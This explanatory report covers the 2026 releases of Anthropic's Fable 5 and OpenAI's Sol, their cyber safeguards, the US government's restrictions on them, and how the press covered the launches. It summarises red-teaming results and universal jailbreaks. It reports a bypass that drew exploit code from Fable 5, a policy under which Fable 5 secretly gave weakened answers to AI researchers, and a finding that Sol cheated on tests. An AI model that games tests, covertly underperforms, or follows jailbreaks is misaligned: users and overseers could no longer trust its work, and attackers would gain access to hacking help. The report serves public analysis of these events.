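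Anthropic's best evidence for its safeguards is a test in which an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get each of several Anthropic models to complete a short hacking task. When blocked, the attacker could go back and try another route. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were simple enough for the older models, so Fable 5's low figure can't be due to a lack of ability. The results show a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier safeguards, at least against this attacker.

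Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. On 30 June it still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A researcher had claimed a jailbreak days after the launch. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Because of fallback, jailbreakers can mistake another model's output for Fable 5's as easily as benchmark testers can.

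OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for a month. A search that large can still miss an attack that a clever person would find.

OpenAI tried its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its defences, the success rate of this known attack fell to zero.

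UK AISI tested Sol's safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs between them, and found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long attacks and seemed to leave Sol's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before the public release, but the institute expected further testing to reveal more like them.

When each model went on public sale, UK AISI had therefore fully broken Sol's safeguards but only partly broken Fable 5's. This favours Anthropic, but by less than it seems. OpenAI let the testers read the safety reasoner's thinking and its exact policy, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this, and Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 test mentions no such help. UK AISI also warned that its time on Fable 5 was short, that it had to adapt its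 methods, and that the effort involved shouldn't be compared with its tests of other models.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is usually more informative than whether someone broke it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Testers broke Sol's safeguards "often within hours", which suggests that it wasn't much harder to break, although by then they had more experience with OpenAI's defences.

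OpenAI's other headline figure, which first appeared in the July system card, is that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of previous models. The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI published neither the number of blocks nor the share that were mistakes. If the older safeguards caught a quarter of all harmful activity, catching all of it would be only a fourfold increase. The rest of the tenfold increase would have to come from more attempts, a broader definition of harm, or mistaken blocks. OpenAI also reports that the safety reasoner performed about as well in testing as it had for GPT-5.5, so blocking a wider range of activity probably explains much of the rise.

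After the June suspension, which followed a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, the company proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by severity. A simple count would treat trivial and dangerous ones alike. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to discover. If it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same output would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

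This is a sensible way to measure harm, but the score depends on what rival models can do. Sol's public release probably lowered the severity of some Fable 5 jailbreaks, even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

### The cost to legitimate users

At launch, fallback affected most requests about biology and chemistry, though it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

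The biology filter was deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Precision is difficult because beneficial and harmful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results and students asking about coursework now faced far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

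OpenAI warned users of the June preview that Sol might refuse legitimate requests, or pause while the larger model reviewed an answer. It gave no overall rate to compare with Anthropic's 5%. OpenAI also tested Sol on biology without the outside filters. Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But its rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, which left more for the filters to catch.

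Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests sent through other companies' cloud services. It has a good security reason to do this, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log all human access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. But businesses that require zero data retention, meaning that the supplier stores nothing, couldn't use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on those terms.

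OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's data log requirement. On 19 August it announced that it was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the next day that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would let them hold the data themselves.

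Anthropic's support page keeps its standard terms as the default and offers customer-held storage as an option, to be introduced in phases from autumn 2026. Under that option, the monitoring data still exists, but it is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the result as a reversal, which is a little too strong.

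### The hidden limit on AI research

One of Fable 5's safeguards applied to people building frontier AI models, such as those designing the systems that train them. Anthropic disclosed in the original system card that Fable 5 would deliberately give these users weakened answers without telling them.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic could modify the user's prompt, use steering vectors (patterns added to a model's activations to change its behaviour), or fine-tune only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

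Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic didn't explain why the limit had to be secret. One possible reason is that people can work around a filter more easily if they can see when it acts.

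Secrecy caused most of the anger. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" supported the theory that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. The policy affected only a small share of traffic, but anyone working near the restricted subjects had to consider that it might have affected them. If a researcher's training code performed badly, she couldn't tell whether her idea was wrong or the policy had weakened Fable 5's help.

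Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. AI would then keep advancing, he argued, and Anthropic would gain power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, also argued that concentrating these abilities in one company would slow science.

Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go openly to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity requests already did. The spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false alarms while the company refined the new classifiers.

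That settled the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint. *Behold Mythos!* compares the remaining restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build products that compete with its own. Anthropic's concern about careless developers is reasonable, but a filter based on the subject of a request can't distinguish them from careful ones. It also doesn't reduce the risk that Anthropic itself moves too fast.

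### Whom to serve first

The two companies' access policies differed less in practice than their arguments for them did. The companies mainly disagreed about how widely to share advanced security skills while defenders were still fixing their software.

Anthropic began with organisations whose software many people depend on. If one of them fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, so a small programme can protect many people. It also leaves fewer opportunities to misuse the model.

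But this leaves out defenders who can't rely on somebody else's repairs. A hospital with its own software, or a volunteer who maintains a small project, gets Fable 5, which hands over the job when they ask it to attack their own systems as an intruder would. Anthropic planned a programme that more security organisations could apply to, but Dianne Penn, its head of product management, had no clear timeline for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In September the successor model, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

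OpenAI made a similar objection when the government asked it to limit Sol's preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such limits keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. OpenAI argued that broad access was safer for the time being because Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws before models became better at attacking.

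The weakness in OpenAI's case is that it covers only "well-defended" targets, and many targets aren't. OpenAI wrote in its own threat analysis that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had become significantly better at finding and exploiting flaws in poorly defended systems, potentially on a large scale. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. Once the fix is out, attackers can sometimes work out from it how to exploit systems that lack it. OpenAI relies on its safeguards to prevent mass abuse until users have installed the fix, but UK AISI had repeatedly broken those safeguards within hours. Account bans and continued monitoring might still stop a large campaign after it began, but they would do less against an attacker who needed only one success.

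## What the US government did to each release

In June 2026 the US government twice changed AI companies' plans for who could use their models. It ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold Sol back from the public. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI at the start of the month, but the system it called for did not yet exist when officials took either step.

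### The executive order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up two things. One was the classified testing that decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that make them. According to the order's text on the White House website, the framework would let a developer:

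- ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order places the 30 days before the release to partners, though summaries of it, such as one by the law firm King & Spalding, often describe them as coming before the public release. A developer who followed the order closely would therefore give access to the government first, then to partners, then to everyone else. The order sets no time limit for the partner-only stage.

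Another clause states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models before release as the government vets drugs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In May, Trump pulled an earlier draft of the order hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft also ruled out licensing but allowed 90 days of government access instead of 30. When the final order came out, the White House wrote on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, and called such oversight overreach.

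The clause limits only what agencies can claim that one section of the order allows them to do. The order's general provisions let agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the text, although this plainly conflicted with the White House's promises.

The framework was not due until 1 August, so neither company could have followed it in June. OpenAI executives told reporters on 26 June that the framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

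### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. American customers could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not quickly check customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Some developers' automated work froze partway through a task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

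The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which in AI cases Commerce had mainly applied to advanced chips. Rozenshtein argues that the regulations cover technology as well as physical goods, and that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. A later report in The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, supports this guess by describing Commerce as dropping a licence requirement.

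Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this framework plausible but sees a gap in it. When a customer in France uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only text. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. Commerce could argue that instructions for a cyberattack are themselves controlled technology. That would justify blocking some answers, but to justify cutting off foreign users entirely, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

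Another problem, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is that Commerce's export bureau has said potential access to information is not a release of it, and an answer the model hasn't written yet is only potentially accessible. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

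### What lay behind the directive

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about it personally, according to a news article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown, so its concern was probably sincere.

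The severity of the bypass is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein relays Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that it used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a similar account that an unnamed official gave Axios, in which the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

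Anthropic replied on 12 June that the letter contained no details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company didn't mention an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

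Two weeks later Anthropic published its own test results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the examples in the report didn't show anything an attacker couldn't already do with other models.

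They are good evidence against Sacks's description, but not conclusive. A weaker model's success on the same examples doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with the same prompt and a harder target. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but it was not a neutral judge. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only finding flaws. It mentioned the exploit code in its second, and Fable 5's filters were supposed to block building exploits.

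Critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. The government imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. But within two weeks it asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, which suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as Anthropic.

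### How the two models came back

Reports on 26 and 27 June said that Mythos 5 was returning, and Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access. These accounts are consistent because they describe different groups of users.

On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Engadget put the number of approved organisations at around 100, about half of the roughly 200 firms that had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier in the month. Anthropic then had to set up access for each approved organisation, and by 30 June it had done so for a set of American organisations.

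On 27 June Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios, although other agencies had already judged it safe to return. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

Some Mythos 5 users had to wait longer. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to serve them, so the government evidently kept some say over Mythos 5 after its formal order ended.

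In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and research
- work with other companies on a voluntary security standard

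The first promise closely resembles the access that the executive order had called voluntary. Anthropic says that its commitments partly continued nearly two years of work with the government, so the directive didn't produce all of them. But the company announced them on the day the controls ended, when it had an obvious reason to agree. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (Bove, 2026).

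Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined the safeguards before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the finding is awkward for the department, which had just kept Fable 5 offline over the earlier safeguards.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed the government its models and release plans in advance. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed employees about the plan on 25 June and said he hoped for a wider release a couple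 of weeks later, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026).

On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access to Sol, Terra and Luna. Altman wrote on X that the company had planned an open launch for that day.

OpenAI left it unclear how much control the government had over the list. Its post says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. But The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) states that the government approved each partner individually, citing Bloomberg. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI itself said that the government had to clear customers first.

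The government probably approved the customers. The news reports may share sources, but Roytburg and Nolan's is hard to dismiss because it cites OpenAI as its source. OpenAI's wording is also compatible with approval, since a company can share a list of names and then wait for permission. OpenAI may well have proposed the names, since the executive order provided for developers and officials to choose partners together. It is less clear how closely officials examined each customer, or whether they rejected any.

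The preview ended because the government agreed to a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the decision on 7 July. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public on 9 July. By 8 July, OpenAI was already expanding preview access worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

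Commerce's AI standards body had evaluated the models first, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), which summarizes Axios' reporting. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026). The decision therefore seems to have resulted from both testing and negotiation, though outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

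### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding export-control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated reason | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | General security concerns |
| Who went without | All users of both models | Everyone except about 20 organisations |
| How long | Fable 5: 19 days. Mythos 5: at least 14 days, and longer for foreign partners | 13 days |

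The two periods were similar in length, but the disruption was worse for Anthropic's customers because they had already begun to rely on Fable 5 when it became unavailable. OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new model.

The government also seems to have judged the two models' safeguards differently. It took Fable 5 offline over what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak, but cleared Sol even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. This may be because OpenAI had worked to fix each jailbreak before the public release, and because Sol was somewhat worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits. Still, if the government applied the same rule to both companies, it would have to explain why only the Fable 5 bypass justified an emergency order.

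OpenAI and Anthropic both did what the government wanted, Anthropic within hours, and both objected in writing on the same day. Anthropic wrote that the directive did not meet its standards for a fair process, and OpenAI wrote that such limits shouldn't become the long-term default. According to Axios, both were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a settled procedure. Their public conduct was more alike than The Next Web suggested when it contrasted OpenAI's decision to cooperate with Anthropic's experience and called their approaches opposite.

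Anthropic was arguably more willing in principle than OpenAI to accept government control. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic objected that the decision was not based on a law with clear standards.

The contrast is more accurate for the period before the directive. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused an informal request and then obeyed a legal order, whereas OpenAI agreed to an informal request and never received an order. But the government asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw a product people were already using, a much bigger demand than delaying a launch. OpenAI had also just seen that a company that refused could receive a legal order.

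### Arguments for and against government gating

The need to act quickly is a good argument for emergency powers. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out an export lawyer's case for the directive. Export law has always covered software and other intangible technology, and it is meant to control things like a model that can help both attackers and defenders. If officials think that foreigners could use a jailbreak to obtain dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and study the technical details afterwards, because officials can lift a mistaken suspension within weeks but can't take back a working exploit once an attacker has it.

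More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts signed an open letter arguing that the suspension also harmed security, because defenders needed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that this need outweighed the risk from jailbreaks. OpenAI made the same complaint about Sol's preview. The strength of these arguments depends on how much more the restricted model can do than the models that remain available. Anthropic found no difference, at least on Amazon's examples.

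RANE (2026) argued in late June that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies. Delays of 13 and 19 days probably did little direct harm of that kind, but foreign customers' loss of trust may last longer. After the shutdown, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The administration was promoting exports of American AI at the time. Dean Ball, its former adviser, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to cut off foreign users abruptly showed it no longer cared about its own export strategy.

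Some critics of the June decisions wanted stricter rules. One article in Just Security praises the executive order for creating a government test that could show when a model has become dangerous, but criticizes it for not making review mandatory. Another Just Security article explains that the president could not impose a general permit requirement without a basis in an existing law, which the order doesn't cite, or a new law from Congress. Courts would quickly block a requirement that had neither. Informal pressure on a company probably carries less legal risk for the government, because a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge in court.

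### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI did not legally need a licence to release its models, but it waited for the government's approval and released them two days after news of the approval. The government did impose a formal licence requirement on Anthropic, but after the release and under export law.

Writers with very different politics concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation did so in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's preview. In July the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and complained that the government had justified the action against Fable 5 without reporting any expert-led evaluation. The most detailed version of the argument is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written in August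 for the liberal Center for American Progress.

Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did, because the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. After that, a request to OpenAI was voluntary in name only. He doesn't oppose all government control, and allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He worries mainly that a president could use secret rules to favour friends. For example, the government could approve the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

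Conner's argument fits what happened in June and July well. But two cases in a month are weak evidence of a system, and the threat to OpenAI is inferred. The company said it agreed because doing so was the quickest way to a broad release, and it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the government. A better test would come if a developer refused a request and released its model anyway. If the government then did nothing, "voluntary" would be a fair description.

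### The framework since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. It was still withholding the document from the public on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had seen the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Small developers can't easily prepare for a review without knowing what the reviewers want.

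The framework was still unpublished when Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare on 13 October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists basic uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety testing, because the UK AI Security Institute, which found the universal jailbreaks in Sol, is part of a foreign government.

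By that date the White House and several leading AI companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation and welcomes much of it, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered.

Congress may start asking more questions about these arrangements. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight in the coming year. The law firm advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and check that any commitments matched what they were telling Congress and regulators.

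## How the press reported the launch

On 26 June the financial news site Benzinga reported OpenAI's launch under a headline containing the phrase "As AI Arms Race Escalates". With the word "as", the headline presents the escalating race as something readers already know about and leaves open whether Sol contributed to it. The phrase could refer to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between the United States and China.

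Among 20 reports from 26 to 30 June, only Benzinga's had the word "race" in its headline. Most of the others led with the US government's role in the launch.

### Twenty headlines

The 20 reports are a convenience sample of English and Chinese news items that were easy to find online. Each report's main frame, the angle from which it presents the event, is classified by its headline alone.

Fourteen headlines are about the limit on access. They describe the same event but give different impressions of who was in charge:

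- Two reporters had Trump or his administration directing events: Curry (2026), in *Trump Pushes OpenAI to Stagger GPT-5.6 Release*, and McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.
- Two headlines had OpenAI consenting. In Fortune, Roytburg and Nolan reported that it "agrees" to a staggered rollout, while Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, made the consent sound reluctant.
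- Six had OpenAI holding back its own model because of the government: Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 public release after request from Trump administration*, IANS's *OpenAI limits new GPT-5.6 models for select partners over US govt request* (2026), Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) and MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026).
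- Four concentrated on the conditions of access. Axios had the model coming out "under restrictions", and The Next Web had the government approving each partner. The other two were Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, and Newsquawk's *OpenAI plans to make GPT-5.6 generally available in the coming weeks* (2026), a one-line market bulletin that relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

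Benzinga's headline is one of four about a race or rivalry. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026), on the technology site SiliconANGLE, gave OpenAI a motive that the company hadn't stated. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* mentions both the rivalry and the government's role, and its full headline adds that OpenAI calls such access "unsustainable". OpenAI's post doesn't use that word, but Altman had told staff in a memo, quoted by Hiru News, that he wanted "a more sustainable approach for future releases".

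Xinzhiyuan (2026), a Chinese AI news outlet, was the most triumphant of the four. Its headline means roughly that OpenAI's "solar system" erupts and breaks through the myth. This is a pun on "Mythos", which the article translates as the Chinese word for myth.

Two other Chinese headlines presented Sol as a product. Sina's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6系列模型，旗舰版Sol为目前最强* (2026) announces the models and calls Sol the strongest so far. TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了：旗舰版碾压GPT-5.5，价格却没涨* (2026) says the flagship crushes GPT-5.5 but the price hasn't gone up. "Crushes" is combative, but the comparison is with OpenAI's own previous model. TMTPost's summary compares the range to Apple's line of chips.

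| Main frame | Headlines | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Government gate | 14 | Axios, Reuters, ABC News, Roytburg and Nolan, The Next Web, McNeal, Sunil, MLex, Newsquawk, Combs, IANS, Bernama, Curry, Harvey |
| Race or rivalry | 4 | Benzinga, Deutscher, The Decoder, Xinzhiyuan |
| Product and price | 2 | Sina, TMTPost |
| Safety | 0 | – |

The Decoder could reasonably go in the first row, which would make the count 15 to 3. The zero for safety depends on how that category is defined. McNeal's headline mentioned "security concerns" and ABC News's mentioned a "cybersecurity review", but both mainly reported the government's response. No headline in the sample led with a safety topic such as OpenAI's safeguards or METR's finding that Sol cheated on tests.

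The headline that came closest to being about safety was for a report already in the table. The Chinese portal ifeng republished Xinzhiyuan's article under a new headline that means roughly "strongest ever, but badly tripped up by itself". This may refer to the article's passage on Sol's misbehaviour, or to the restricted launch, which is the subject of the portal's summary. The same text was presented as a victory on one site and as a self-inflicted problem on another, so a headline is only a rough guide to an article's content.

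The sample can't show what share of all coverage used each frame. The 20 reports weren't chosen at random, and they include none taken directly from Bloomberg, CNBC or the New York Times. Even in a random sample of 20, four race headlines would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The count also isn't weighted by readership. ABC News printed an Associated Press story and Bernama a story from the German agency dpa. A wire story can appear in many papers, but each counts once, the same as a report on a small website. The reports also aren't independent of each other. eWeek published both Curry's and Harvey's at the same time on 29 June, and several reporters relied on the same leaked remarks by Altman.

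### Why the government came first

The press reported the government's request before GPT-5.6 launched on Friday 26 June, and the launch confirmed those reports. The Information broke the news, reporting that Altman had told staff on Wednesday that the model would go to a small group first. Axios had also reported the request by Thursday evening. In *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, Washenko (2026) wrote for Engadget, "So much for voluntary review."

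Hardly anyone could try Sol, so reporters had only OpenAI's figures to show how good it was, whereas the government's request was a real event with consequences for customers and other AI companies. It was also the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic often claim to have beaten each other on some benchmark.

OpenAI itself encouraged this framing. It objected to the arrangement in the third paragraph of its launch post, and The Next Web, The Decoder, ABC News and Fortune all quoted the phrase "long-term default" from that paragraph. Altman was sharper on X, in remarks quoted by Reuters, writing that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* suggested that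 OpenAI's comments on the process were perhaps the most interesting part of the release.

Some of these reports quoted people talking about a weapon or a race, but they were not talking about OpenAI trying to overtake Anthropic. ABC News quoted the investor David Sacks as saying that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Later in the same report, the security expert Alex Stamos argued that if the administration wanted to beat China "in this race", shutting down Fable was about the dumbest thing it could do.

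A few short summaries were also unclear about what the government had asked for. Combs's reads "ChatGPT maker agrees to give government a preview of its latest AI models", but OpenAI had already shown officials the models before the launch. On 26 June it agreed to limit everyone else's access.

### The claims of victory

OpenAI announced on 26 June that Sol "sets a new state of the art" on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work. This was its only claim that amounted to saying Sol beat Mythos 5. In the body text of the announcement, OpenAI never names Mythos 5, Claude or Anthropic. The only rival model it mentions there is Mythos Preview, and it says Sol is "competitive with" that model on ExploitBench, the test of building browser exploits. OpenAI also calls Sol "our strongest model yet", which compares it only with OpenAI's earlier models.

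OpenAI was more direct in its charts, two of which The Decoder reproduced. The Terminal-Bench chart shows Mythos 5 just below Sol. The ExploitBench chart shows Sol level with Mythos Preview at around 150,000 output tokens, and Mythos 5 ahead of both at around 80%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that models without token figures appear as dotted horizontal lines. OpenAI thus published the less flattering comparison in June, but left it out of the sentence that reporters were likely to quote.

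Four reports compared Sol's scores with those of Anthropic's models in some detail, and only two mentioned that Mythos 5 was ahead on ExploitBench:

| Report | Coding, against Mythos 5 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Deutscher | Sol ahead | Sol nearly level with Mythos Preview |
| Xinzhiyuan | Sol ahead | Sol nearly level with Mythos Preview |
| The Decoder | Sol ahead | Sol level with Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 ahead |
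| Roytburg and Nolan | No comparison | Sol slightly behind Mythos 5 |

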